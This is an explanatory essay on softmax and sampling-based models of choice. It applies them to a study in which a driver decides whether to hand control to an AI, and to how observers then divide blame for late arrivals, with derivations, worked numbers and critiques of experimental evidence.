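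### The cost of choosing well

A third derivation, in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, makes the limit on reasoning explicit. Ortega and Braun (2012) assume that a person has default behaviour and that departing from it takes effort. They also assume that this effort depends only on probabilities, rises as an event becomes less likely, and adds up over successive steps. It follows that the effort is measured by the logarithm of the event's probability.

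Suppose Jane's default is a coin flip, and let q be the probability that she chooses the AI after thinking about it. She then looks for the q that maximises

qΔ − (1/θ) · [q · ln(2q) + (1 − q) · ln(2(1 − q))]

The first term is her gain in expected success compared with always driving herself. The second is the penalty for moving away from the coin flip. At the best q, the derivative of the expression with respect to q is zero, so Δ = (1/θ) · ln(q/(1 − q)). Solving for q gives the softmax rule again. Here θ is high when thinking takes little effort.

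With both routes open and θ at 8, Jane has a 0.625 probability of success if she chooses by coin flip, with no penalty. If she always chose the AI, her probability of success would be 0.75, but a penalty of 0.087 would reduce the value to 0.663. Choosing the AI 88 percent of the time gives a success probability of 0.72 and a penalty of only 0.041, for a value of 0.679, the highest she can reach.

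The default can favor one option over the other. Ortega and Braun's general formula multiplies each option's exponential by its default probability. If the AI is already driving, a passenger might leave it in control nine times out of ten without thinking. These default odds of 9 to 1 then multiply the softmax odds. With B closed, she would let the AI carry on 77 percent of the time, instead of 27 percent, even though she thinks she is the better driver. Tsirtsis and colleagues' rule has no such term, so it gives the same probability whichever driver is in control when the AI asks.

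In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay derive a similar formula from how much a person should find out before choosing. In their model, people can ask any questions about the options, but gathering information lowers their payoff in proportion to the expected reduction in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. That reduction is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they need to ask. If each unit of information lowers the payoff by c, the best strategy gives choice probabilities proportional to exp(S/c) times a weight for each option, so c corresponds to 1/θ. With θ at 8, getting the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question would be as bad for Jane as losing about 8.7 percentage points of success probability.

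Each weight is the average probability of choosing that option, before the person has looked into anything. The weights depend on what the person believes at the start and on how hard it is to get information. Matějka and McKay prove that if the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to plain softmax.

Jane can tell the two drivers apart because she knows that the AI has traffic data and she has the map of closures. Suppose that before looking into the matter, she thinks the AI is equally likely to be ahead by 0.25 or behind by 0.125. With the same cost of information, her best strategy is to choose the AI 95 percent of the time when it is ahead and 48 percent when it is behind. Plain softmax gives 88 and 27 percent. Her percentages are higher in both cases because she already expected the AI to do better on average.

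### Whether Jane is boundedly rational

Luce's axiom does not support the claim, because it describes a pattern of choices without assuming any limit on the person. The noise account supports it only if the noise comes from Jane's mistakes. The accounts based on limited time or attention support it directly, since they derive the randomness from a sensible response to those limits.

But they do not quite fit the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues built. Their Jane has done most of the thinking by the time she applies the softmax rule, and picking the larger of two numbers should take almost no effort. The effort of thinking would explain the randomness better if the randomness arose because she stopped simulating early.

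It is also unclear how she would find the best trade-off between success and the effort of thinking. This is a harder problem than choosing the better driver, so someone with little capacity for thought could hardly be expected to solve it. Ortega and Braun answer that she searches at random until her time runs out and takes the best option found so far, without trying to solve the harder problem. Only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off.

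They illustrate this with a person who draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest. More draws make the best ball more likely, much as a higher θ does. The comparison works less well for two drivers. If Jane considered a driver at random three times and kept the better one she saw, she would miss the better driver one time in eight, close to the 12 percent that softmax gives at a lead of 0.25. But she would miss just as often at a lead of 0.01 or 0.9, because the search depends only on which driver is better, not by how much.

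Tsirtsis and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. They write that people "behave rationally" when choosing, and later say that their fixed settings, including θ, control "the uncertainty of the model". The second description is closer to the economists' view, in which the randomness reflects what the modeller doesn't know.

### When both sides choose this way

Jane's AI asks its question without considering how she will answer. But when each side's chance of success depends on the other's choice, the softmax rule is not enough on its own, because each side must also predict the other's noisy choice.

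McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed handling such cases with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which everyone chooses with a noisy rule such as softmax and everyone's belief about the others matches how the others actually choose. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. As the noise in the softmax version shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Ortega and Braun point out that these models assume a uniform default, which leaves out any habit of favouring one option.

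Suppose Jane and a neighbour leave for work at the same time, and each can either drive or let an AI drive. Both AIs would take the same clear road. Each person has a 0.5 chance of arriving on time if they drive themselves. If they let the AI drive, the chance is 0.9 when the other person drives themselves, but 0.4 when both use their AIs, because the cars then slow each other down.

If Jane ignored her neighbour, she would estimate that the AI's chance of success was 0.4 higher than her own, and she would choose it 96 percent of the time. But if the neighbour did the same, the AI's real chance would be only about 0.42, which is worse than driving. Their beliefs match their choices when each lets the AI drive 65 percent of the time. The AI's chance is then about 0.575, and with that lead of 0.075, each chooses it 65 percent of the time. In the Nash equilibrium where both behave alike, each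 would choose the AI 80 percent of the time, but the noise in their choices pulls this towards one half.

Experiments with simple games have found a similar pull. Goeree and colleagues describe one in which two players each insist or give way. If only one insists, that player earns 6 and the other earns 2. Otherwise both earn nothing. In the Nash equilibrium where both players behave alike, each gives way 25 percent of the time. Participants gave way 37 percent of the time, and a quantal response equilibrium with a sensitivity of 0.4 predicts about 40 percent. The same sensitivity also gave predictions close to the results of an experiment with a different game, but Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a value to carry over from one game to another.

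In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) object that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game, even under strong assumptions about the noise. Goeree and colleagues reply that this flexibility disappears if the noise terms are independent and follow the same distribution, as researchers normally assume. The theory then predicts, for instance, that people choose the worse of two options no more than half the time.

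That restriction is weak when there is only one situation to explain. If people chose the better driver on 70 percent of identical trips, some value of θ would fit that figure perfectly, and different values would fit other figures between 50 and 100 percent. Testing the softmax rule requires fitting a single θ to trips on which the better driver's lead varies.

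## When only a few simulations are run

Jane's decision is random because her estimates, which come from a limited number of imagined trips, vary by chance, and because the softmax rule adds noise to her choice. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran 300 simulations in each grid, enough that the error in the estimates hardly matters. But a driver with a few seconds to answer might imagine each option only once or twice.

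Let p_AI and p_Jane be the success probabilities that Jane would find if she could go on simulating forever. Suppose that in L runs of each driver, the AI succeeds i times and Jane succeeds j times. The AI's estimated lead is then (i − j)/L, and she applies the softmax rule to that figure. Averaging over all the counts she might get gives the probability that she lets the AI drive:

π(AI) = Σᵢ Σⱼ B(i; L, p_AI) · B(j; L, p_Jane) / [1 + exp(−θ(i − j)/L)]

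Both sums run from 0 to L. B(i; L, p) is the binomial probability of i successes in L independent runs, C(L, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(L − i), where C(L, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the L runs succeed.

In the two-route example with both routes open, p_AI is 0.75 and p_Jane is 0.5. If L is 1, the probability that only the AI's run succeeds is 0.375, and Jane then almost always lets it drive. The probability that only her own run succeeds is 0.125, and she then almost always drives. Otherwise, both runs succeed or both fail, and she chooses at random. With θ at 8, her probability of letting the AI drive is 0.375 × 0.9997 + 0.125 × 0.0003 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.625.

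The table repeats the calculation for other values of L. It also covers the case where Jane has no choice noise, so she always picks the driver with more successes and flips a coin if they tie. The "apparent θ" is the value a researcher would infer from her choices if they assumed her estimates were exact.

| Runs per driver (L) | Lets AI drive, θ = 8 | Apparent θ | Lets AI drive, no choice noise | Apparent θ |
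|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 2.0 | 0.625 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.765 | 4.7 | 0.813 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 5.5 | 0.877 | 7.9 |
| 300 | 0.877 | 7.9 | over 0.9999 | very large |
| No limit | 0.881 | 8.0 | 1 | infinite |

Errors in the estimates are as likely to favour one driver as the other, but on average they bring the choice probability closer to 50 percent, because the softmax curve flattens as the lead grows. If Jane overestimates the AI's lead of 0.25 by 0.2, her probability of choosing it rises from 88 to 97 percent. If she underestimates the lead by 0.2, it falls to 60 percent.

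### One imagined trip for each driver

Without choice noise, the result for a single run has a simple form. Jane prefers the AI if its run succeeds and hers fails, which has probability p_AI(1 − p_Jane). She prefers herself with probability p_Jane(1 − p_AI). Subtracting the second from the first leaves p_AI − p_Jane, the AI's true lead Δ. She splits the ties evenly, so

π(AI) = (1 + Δ)/2

This is exact for any pair of chances. Softmax noise with θ at 8 barely changes it, because the lead in a single pair of runs is always −1, 0 or 1, and Jane almost never picks a driver who is behind by 1.

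The formula describes a straight line. It has the same slope as a softmax curve with θ at 2 where the drivers are equally likely to succeed, and the two stay close over most of the range. When one driver's chance of success is 0.5 higher, the line gives a 75 percent chance of choosing that driver and the curve gives 73 percent. They differ clearly only when one driver is far ahead. At a lead of 0.9, the figures are 95 and 86 percent. A researcher who saw Jane's choices on ordinary trips might therefore conclude that she knows the chances exactly and chooses carelessly, when she actually chooses carefully but has imagined each trip only once.

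### Few simulations or noisy choices

Choices alone can barely distinguish the effect of L from that of θ. In the table, Jane lets the AI drive 87.7 percent of the time whether she runs ten simulations with no choice noise or 300 simulations with a θ of 8. The two probabilities differ by about 0.00005, so no realistic number of decisions at these chances of success would distinguish the two cases.

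Using trips where the AI has a different lead over Jane makes it only a little easier to tell the two Janes apart. If the AI's chance of success is 0.6 and Jane's is 0.5, the first Jane lets the AI drive 67 percent of the time and the second 69 percent. An experiment would need thousands of decisions to detect that difference.

A better design keeps the AI's lead the same and changes how much the outcomes vary. The AI leads by 0.25 whether the chances are 1 and 0.75 or 0.625 and 0.375. With exact estimates, softmax gives the same probability for both pairs. But in the first pair the AI succeeds in every simulation, so Jane's estimates vary less by chance. With ten simulations and no choice noise, she chooses the AI 97 percent of the time in the first pair and 87 percent in the second. With 300 simulations and a θ of 8, she chooses it 88 percent of the time in both. A hundred decisions for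 each pair would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.

This design fails if people run just one simulation, because (1 + Δ)/2 depends only on the lead. Another weakness is that a person who especially likes certainty would also favour the AI more in the first pair, however many simulations they run.

Researchers could also ask Jane for her two estimates before she decides. If she reports the share of successful runs, her estimate of a 0.5 chance will have a standard deviation of 0.16 with ten runs and 0.03 with 300. Dividing p(1 − p) by the variance of her reports gives L. Researchers can then estimate θ separately from her choices, because a person without choice noise always picks the driver she has just rated higher. But asking may make her simulate more than she otherwise would.

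Asking Jane about the same trip twice helps separate the two kinds of randomness only if she reuses her first set of imagined trips. If she meets the trip again a week later and imagines it afresh, both kinds make her answers vary in the same way. But if the AI asks again at once, she may still have the first set in mind. The Jane with ten simulations and no choice noise would then give the same answer on about 95 percent of trips, changing it only when a tie makes her flip the coin again. The Jane with 300 simulations and a θ of 8 would repeat her answer on only 79 percent of trips. A real person might also repeat an answer just to seem consistent, so researchers would need to disguise the second question.

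Time pressure should reduce the number of simulations, L. If θ stays at 8, going from ten runs to one lowers the probability of choosing the AI from 0.80 to 0.62. But hurried people may also choose more carelessly, as the derivation of softmax from deliberation time allows. Varying the time limit is therefore most informative when people also report their estimates of the chances of success, because the spread of those estimates would show whether L had changed.

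### How many simulations people run

Some evidence for small samples comes from consistency among each person's answers. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier reanalysis of data from more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. An ideal learner would weigh every rule that fits the examples and classify each new object by the weighted average. The proportions of people who put each object in a category matched this ideal almost perfectly, but individuals' answers across seven test objects did not, even after the researchers allowed for random slips on each object. Each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout. Choice noise that affects each answer separately would not produce this pattern, so the result favours small samples in a way that data with only one choice per person could not.

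In another study that Vul and colleagues discuss, people predicted everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median prediction was close to the ideal one, but individual predictions varied widely. Other researchers later found that they could account for the data by assuming that each person relied on two remembered examples.

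Vul and colleagues argue that using so few samples can be sensible. In their model, a person choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport imagines several possible states of the traffic and takes the route that does better in most of them. If every level of difficulty is equally common, a guess is right 50 percent of the time and a perfectly informed choice is right 75 percent of the time. Choosing from one sample is right 67 percent of the time, and choosing from three is right 70 percent of the time.

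Each sample also takes time that could go to other decisions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and acting on a decision takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues calculate that a person then earns the most points per minute by drawing one sample for each decision.

Jane's case is less extreme, because her answer commits her to the rest of the drive. If she needs five seconds to imagine a trip and has about nine minutes to go, acting takes about 112 times as long as drawing one sample. At that ratio, one strategy Vul and colleagues analysed is to stop as soon as three samples favour the same option, which takes at most five samples. But they assume that the person faces a steady stream of decisions and wants to get through many of them. Jane has only one decision to make, and if the AI is already driving, she loses little by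 thinking for longer.

Vul and colleagues tested whether people take more samples when more is at stake by reanalysing 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. If one outcome occurs on 70 percent of trials, the best strategy is to predict it every time. A person who bases each prediction on a single sampled outcome will predict it only 70 percent of the time, and larger samples bring the figure closer to 100. They converted people's choices into an effective number of samples and compared it with how much people would gain by always choosing the more likely outcome. The logarithms of the two quantities correlated at 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81.

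The correlation is decent evidence that higher stakes make choices less random, but weak evidence about the number of samples, because the conversion attributes all the randomness to sampling. The correlation would look the same if the number of samples stayed fixed and θ rose with the stakes.

#### Unfamiliar games

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* by using people's reported estimates. They showed 238 participants the rules of simple board games, almost all of which were new to them. The 121 games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different board sizes and rules for winning. Each participant judged ten of them, plus tic-tac-toe itself, without playing an opponent. Participants had to think about each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on an empty board. They then estimated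 how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw.

In the model that Collins and colleagues tested, a person imagines a few complete games between two novices and bases an estimate on the results. Each imagined player looks only one move ahead, scores the possible moves by whether they extend a line or block the opponent's, and picks one with a softmax rule. The model's average estimates accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average judgments across the games. Because of random differences between participants, the most any model could account for was about 82 percent. A version with players who look about five moves ahead accounted for 65 percent, and one with players who move at random accounted for 47 percent.

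We can learn little from the averages about how many games each person imagined, because the average of many rough estimates can be accurate. The researchers instead inferred the number from how much participants disagreed. The fewer games each person imagines, the more their estimates for the same game should differ, from nearly identical with hundreds of imagined games to far apart with one. Five to seven imagined games per person gave about as much disagreement as participants showed, and the researchers used six. When they let imagined games stop early and counted those as draws, about four games fit best.

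These figures assume that people disagree only because they imagined different games. If some participants were more pessimistic or understood the rules differently, the true number of simulations would be higher than six. But the researchers had removed the most unusual tenth of the judgments for each game, which makes people look more alike and raises the estimate. They also assumed that the imagined games were independent. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, by Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), instead describes people as drawing samples that resemble the ones just before them. If successive simulated trips had a correlation of 0.5, Jane would learn about as much from ten of them as from four independent ones.

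A second experiment included a decision more like Jane's. In matches between 302 participants, either player could offer a draw, and the opponent had to accept it or play on. Players made 142 offers, and their opponents accepted 83. Collins and colleagues simulated the rest of each game from the current board and used the results in a logistic curve to predict whether the opponent would accept. A player's expected winnings, the number of moves still to come, and how much fun other people expected the game to be all helped predict the decision. The researchers took the figure of six simulations from the first experiment rather than estimating it again from these choices.

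If Jane also simulates about six trips before a commute, her decisions would be much noisier than Tsirtsis and colleagues assume. With θ at 8, she would let the AI drive 76 percent of the time when both routes are open, instead of 88 percent. Six simulated trips would also usually not include a failure that happens once in fifty trips. But a familiar road might be easier to simulate than an unfamiliar game, and Jane may remember real trips as well as imagine new ones.

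#### From counts to estimates

People may not report the raw share of successes. After one imagined trip, that share is either 0 or 1, and few people would call success certain on such thin evidence. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this by combining the count with a general expectation about probabilities. If S of N imagined trips succeed, the estimate is

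(S + β)/(N + 2β)

This is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the simulated results. With β at 1, one successful simulated trip gives an estimate of two thirds. Zhu and colleagues also looked at how often expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful" occur in a large collection of British English, and at what probabilities people assign to them. The best-fitting β was 0.27, which would give an estimate of 0.82 after one successful trip.

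The correction makes estimates less extreme and less variable. With β at 1, corrected reports from ten simulations vary as little as raw shares from about 14. If participants in the board-game study corrected their estimates like this, they imagined fewer games than their disagreement suggests. The average report can help separate the two effects, because luck in sampling does not change the average but the correction pulls it towards one half.

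In two experiments, this model predicted people's average probability judgments better than a rival model in which noise causes the same biases. But either model could fit the spread of individual answers better, depending on how many samples Zhu and colleagues assumed people took.

For Jane's choice, the correction multiplies the estimated lead by L/(L + 2β). With ten runs and β at 1, her θ of 8 would act like a θ of 6.7 applied to the raw shares. A researcher who has only her choices would then have to separate three quantities instead of two.

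### When two drivers sample each other's behaviour

In quantal response equilibrium, both sides use a noisy choice rule. Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, introduce a counterpart in which the only noise comes from small samples. Their example is a newcomer to a town who doesn't know which road to work is the most congested. The newcomer tries each road once and then always takes the one that went best. This may not be the best road, since a baseball game could have blocked that one on the day of the trial. The newcomer then adds to the traffic that the next newcomer will meet.

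In an *S(1) equilibrium*, each player samples each action once, against an opponent who behaves as players typically do, and picks the action with the best result. Play is in equilibrium when the probability of picking each action this way equals the probability with which players typically use it. Players can try the actions out or only imagine them. They need to know which actions they can take, but not how the game works.

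The example of Jane and her neighbour shows the difference from softmax. Each has a 0.5 chance of arriving on time by driving, and letting an AI drive gives 0.9, or 0.4 if both do so. Let x be the probability that each lets the AI drive. The AI's chance is then 0.9 − 0.5x, and its lead over driving is 0.4 − 0.5x. If each imagines one trip per option, the single-run formula requires

x = (1 + 0.4 − 0.5x)/2

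The solution is x = 0.56, compared with 0.65 for softmax at θ = 8 with exact estimates and 0.80 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. With ten imagined trips per option, x is about 0.64, close to the 0.65 found with exact estimates.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that as the number of samples grows, any limit of such equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. They also show that more sampling can leave everyone worse off, as happens with the two neighbours. Each has a 0.57 chance of arriving on time with one imagined trip per option, 0.55 with ten, and 0.5 with unlimited sampling. As estimates improve, more people choose the AI's clear road, until it is no better than driving.

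The theory's predictions can also be quite different from softmax's. In a game with two actions, players in an S(1) equilibrium never choose an action that is worse whatever the opponent does, whereas softmax gives every action some probability. With more than two actions, players who sample can choose such an action too. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books, value their own at 1 and the other person's at 3, and decide separately how many to give away. Each book given away lowers the giver's payoff by 1, whatever the other person does. Yet in one equilibrium, 28 percent of people give one book and 20 percent give both, because they happened to imagine a generous partner when they considered giving and a stingy one when they considered keeping.

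Sampling also gives a reason for an older choice rule. In 1989 the economist Robert Rosenthal studied games in which the difference between the probabilities with which a player chooses two actions is proportional to the difference between their expected payoffs. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the payoffs are chances of success, the rule is (1 + Δ)/2. Osborne and Rubinstein prefer their own account because its players always want the better result and make mistakes only in working out what each action leads to.

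### Fitting the model to people's decisions

An experiment that records switching decisions could estimate L and θ. The researchers would first calculate p_AI and p_Jane for each trip from what the participant knows, running enough simulations to make the sampling error negligible. With 10,000 runs per driver, the standard error of each probability is at most 0.005.

For any pair of values for L and θ, the combined formula gives the probability qₙ that the participant lets the AI drive on trip n. Let yₙ be 1 if the participant does so and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the *likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to all the recorded decisions together, is

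Σₙ [yₙ ln qₙ + (1 − yₙ) ln(1 − qₙ)]

The *maximum-likelihood* estimate is the pair of values that makes this sum largest. Reverdy and Leonard explain that, for softmax with known option values, the sum has a single peak when the data are informative enough, so standard software can find it. The more sharply the sum falls away from the peak, the more precise the estimate is. With exact success probabilities and a true θ of 8, 100 decisions at a lead of 0.25 would give an estimate of θ with a standard error of about 1.2.

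The combined formula lacks that guarantee because it averages over counts and L has to be a whole number. Researchers can instead try each L in turn and find the best θ for it. This would also show how hard it is to separate the effects of L and θ. If 80 out of 100 people let the AI drive when its chance of success is 0.75 and theirs is 0.5, ten simulations with a θ of 8 fit well. But five simulations without choice noise fit almost as well, as do exact estimates with a θ of 5.5. The three likelihoods differ by less than 3 percent.

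A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each pair of values and updates it with the decisions. The board-game study might justify giving most of the initial probability to values of L between 1 and 10. If the final probabilities for L match the initial ones, the decisions contained no information about L, which a single best estimate would not show.

#### Differences between people

Fitting one θ to everyone can produce a curve that doesn't match any individual participant. Suppose half the participants have a θ of 2, half have a θ of 20, and all have exact estimates. Together they choose the better driver 81 percent of the time at a lead of 0.25, as a single θ of about 5.7 would predict. With that θ, the softmax rule predicts 95 percent at a lead of 0.5, but the group reaches only 87 percent. A researcher might wrongly attribute the mismatch to the softmax rule.

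Giving every person or situation a separate value creates the opposite problem. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, used data from 45 people who each walked to a workstation in 16 small grids while a software agent fetched the tool they would need. The researchers estimated a separate choice sensitivity for each position in the grids, based on how often people there stepped along a shortest path. People visited 399 of the 870 positions. In 40 of these, they took such a step less than a tenth of the time. Most of those 40 positions had a single visitor, who made one wrong move.

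With the researchers' formula, a position gets a sensitivity of about 100,000 before scaling if its only visitor steps the right way, and zero if that visitor steps the wrong way. Such values are almost no help in predicting how people would behave there next time. A common compromise is to give each person their own θ but assume that all the θs come from one distribution, and to estimate both together. People with few decisions then get a θ near the average, while those with many can differ from it.

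#### Checking the fit

Before running the experiment, researchers can test whether its design can separate L from θ. They choose values, such as an L of 6 and a θ of 8, generate artificial decisions for the planned trips, and fit the model to them. If the fit often returns an L of 20 and a θ of 5, the design cannot separate them, and changing the trips may be more useful than adding participants. Reverdy and Leonard tried their method on simulated data before applying it to people's choices.

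Once researchers have real decisions, they should fit the model to some of them and predict the rest. Collins and colleagues fitted their model of how much fun people expect a game to be to half of 118 games and tested it on the other half. They also compared models of play on 9,892 moves from 1,808 matches. Their model that looks one move ahead predicted the moves better than models that look further ahead or play randomly, and it accounted for more than half of the moves of 243 out of 302 players. But players were less novice-like near the end of a game, when models that look further ahead did about as well as the one-move model.

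For Jane, the most useful trips to leave out of the fitting would be those where one driver has a large lead. Researchers could fit both models to trips with leads below 0.5, then predict her decisions at a lead of 0.9. At that lead, the model with one imagined trip per driver gives a 95 percent chance that she picks the driver with the lead, while the model with exact estimates and a θ of 2 gives 86 percent.

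## What the responsibility experiment tested

Tsirtsis and colleagues used the choice model to predict how people would divide the blame for Jane's late arrivals. The model supplies the counterfactual expectancy, which is the probability it gives to the answer Jane did not choose.

### From a decision to a share of the blame

Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the *counterfactual simulation model*, an earlier account of how people judge causes. According to this model, when people see one billiard ball hit another, which then drops into a pocket, they imagine what would have happened without the first ball. The more likely it seems that the second ball would have missed the pocket, the more they see the first ball as the cause.

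For Jane, the researchers change her answer to the AI instead of removing a ball. Her predicted responsibility is

r_H = α₁ + α₂E + α₃C + α₄EC

E is the counterfactual expectancy, and C is the probability that the trip would have succeeded if Jane had given the other answer. The researchers estimated the four α values from participants' ratings. The last term lets a missed chance of success count for more when Jane was likely to take it.

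E depends on what Jane believed when the AI asked, while C depends on the real state of the roads, including congestion she didn't know about. In the two-route example with B closed, the softmax rule gives Jane a 73 percent probability of driving. Suppose she lets the AI drive anyway, which makes E 0.73. The AI heads for B, meets the closure, and they are late. C is 1 if A was clear that day, because she would have arrived on time by driving, and 0 if A was congested, because she would have been late either way. The formula predicts that her rating will differ between the two days by α₃ + 0.73α₄, although she knew and did the same things on both.

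E also shows whether Jane made a good decision. Under the softmax rule, E is below 0.5 when she picks the driver she thinks is better and above 0.5 when she picks the other.

The AI makes no switching decision, so its formula has no expectancy term of its own:

r_AI = β₁ + β₂DC_AI + β₃(r_max − r_H)

D is one if the AI drove at least one tile and zero otherwise. C_AI is the probability that the trip would have succeeded without the AI's help, and r_max is the top of the rating scale. The last term assumes that people judge the human first and blame the AI more when they blame the human less.

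### Sixteen late arrivals

The experiment ran online with 50 participants. They read how the grid works and how the two drivers behave, and had to answer six comprehension questions correctly before they could start. Each then saw 16 commutes, all of them failures. Participants stepped through each commute, then watched a replay while they rated how responsible the human and the AI were for not arriving on time, using a slider for each from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Very much").

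The commutes formed eight matched pairs. Both commutes in a pair showed the same moves, the same answer from Jane and the same late arrival. The grids differed only in whether certain traffic spots were congested, which determined whether the other answer would have got her to work on time. The researchers mirrored the paired grids so that participants would not recognise them. Unless Jane has already seen a spot that differs, her belief is the same in both grids, so E should stay the same and only C should change.

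Between pairs, the researchers varied who drove first, whether control changed, and whether Jane's decision was right given what she believed. They generated the drivers' paths with the route policy but wrote Jane's answers by hand, which gave them enough bad decisions to study. The softmax rule would have produced few clearly wrong answers. Because the rule did not generate Jane's answers, her behaviour in the videos is not evidence for it.

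To calculate E and C, the researchers set τ to 2 and θ to 8 and ran 300 simulations in each grid.

### Who got the blame

Participants held Jane more responsible when her decision was wrong. The AI's average responsibility rating was lower than hers and stayed the same whether her decision was right or wrong.

Earlier work had found a similar difference. In research described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which both the human and the car had made mistakes, and they blamed the human more. One possible reason is that Jane makes the final decision about who drives. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found across three experiments that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, especially those who know the effect they may have, but neither formula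 has a term for influence.

In the matched pairs, participants rated Jane an average of 6.48 points more responsible when the other answer would have succeeded (95 percent interval −0.75 to 13.78). If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the probability that the effect is positive is about 96 percent, so there is probably an effect, but it may be very small. Participants also differed a good deal, and some rated Jane the same in both grids or slightly less responsible when the other answer would have worked.

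If the product term matters, this difference should be larger after wrong decisions, because E is higher. It was an estimated 7.27 points larger, but the interval runs from −5.67 to 22.94, so the experiment is too small to confirm that part of the formula.

### How well the formulas fitted

Participants' average ratings of Jane's responsibility correlated at 0.83 with the full formula's predictions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a simple rule that assigns responsibility by how many time steps she spent driving, and its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the ratings. Adding the number of obstacles in the grid, as a measure of difficulty, raised the correlation to 0.54.

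The comparison somewhat favors the full formula, because the formula fits three predictors to only 16 averages. Three predictors unrelated to the ratings would typically reach a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. The full formula's correlation of 0.83 is well above that, and its typical error was 7.9 points, compared with 13.0 for driving time.

For the AI, the simple rule, time spent driving, correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.96) than the researchers' formula did (0.64). The researchers say the AI's ratings varied little between trials, which would make a high correlation less impressive. But the reported errors and correlations imply a standard deviation of about 15 points, close to the 14 for Jane.

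The AI's formula has a weakness that may explain the result. Its β₂ term is zero if the AI never drives, and also if the AI drives all the way on a trip that Jane could not have completed in time either. The formula therefore predicts equal blame for the AI in both cases, unless Jane's own rating differs between them. Driving time distinguishes the two cases. It works less well for Jane because she can be responsible without driving, by letting the AI drive when she had reason to think it would fail.

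#### The comparison table

A formula with more terms can fit the same ratings better without explaining them better, so the researchers compared the models using approximate leave-one-out cross-validation. This estimates how well a model predicts each rating when it is fitted to all the others. A model's score is the sum of the log probability densities it gives to the left-out ratings. The table shows how far each model of Jane's responsibility scores below the best one, and the last column gives the number of participants whose individual ratings each model predicted best.

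| Model | Score behind the full model (standard error) | Participants best described |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0 | 3 |
| E and C, without the product | 2.4 (2.6) | 7 |
| E alone | 5.0 (3.6) | 11 |
| Product of E and C alone | 27.5 (8.0) | 5 |
| Time spent driving | 46.3 (11.1) | 21 |
| C alone | 54.8 (10.5) | 3 |

E accounts for most of the full formula's success. Dropping both C and the product worsens its score by 5.0, less than one and a half standard errors. Averaged over the 800 ratings, this lowers the density given to each rating by about 0.6 percent. C alone predicts the ratings worse than any other single predictor, including driving time. Participants' blame of Jane therefore followed how her decision looked when she made it much more closely than whether the other decision would have worked.

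This supports the choice model, since E is the part that comes from the softmax rule. But the last column shows that time spent driving best described 21 of the 50 people, and the full formula only three.

Part of the reason is that the people who responded to E are split among four related models. The models that contain E best described 26 participants in total. The full formula is also at a disadvantage with one person's data, because fitting it means estimating four numbers from 16 ratings. The group models allowed participants to differ in their average rating but not in how strongly they responded to each factor. If driving time matters a lot to some people and not at all to others, it could predict many individuals' ratings well and still predict the group's ratings poorly.

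None of the six models combines driving time with E, so the table can't show whether people use both. Other research suggests they might. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) report in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* that people who assigned responsibility in a collaborative task considered both how hard the agents tried and how hard they could have tried.

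A related experiment, the first of two in Wu and colleagues' 2023 study of Red and Blue, had much clearer results. Their model predicted Blue's responsibility from Blue's apparent intention and from whether Red would have succeeded without Blue. It best described 38 of 50 participants, and the next-best model was 162.0 behind (standard error 18.5). A rule based on visible features, such as the number of steps each character took, best described none of them. Jane's case may be harder to judge because participants must track what two drivers know and when each knows it.

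### What observers expect and what drivers do

The experiment only indirectly supports the choice model as an account of what observers expect of Jane. The researchers used the model to calculate how likely she was to drive and found that this probability helped predict blame, but they did not ask participants to estimate it.

Wu and colleagues checked more of their model's steps by asking one group of 50 people whether Red would have succeeded without Blue and another group how responsible Blue was. The first group's average answers correlated at 0.95 with the model's simulations. Researchers could run a similar check for Jane by stopping each commute when the AI asks its question and having a separate group predict her answer. They could then compare those predictions with the softmax probabilities before considering blame.

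Without such a check, E could be measuring something other than expectation. A high E means that Jane chose the driver she thought was less likely to succeed. Participants may have blamed her because they thought she should have known better, even if her choice did not surprise them. Many people similarly blame their friends for driving home too fast even when they expected it.

The fit is also weak evidence for the value of θ. Suppose Jane wrongly chooses a driver who is behind by 0.1 on one trip and by 0.25 on another. With θ at 8, E is 0.69 and 0.88. With θ at 2, it is 0.55 and 0.62. The second pair is much closer to one half, but an α₂ three to four times as large would give almost the same difference in blame between these decisions and a coin flip. Since the researchers estimated α₂ from the ratings, a wrong θ could worsen the fit only slightly. They report results for only one pair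 of settings.

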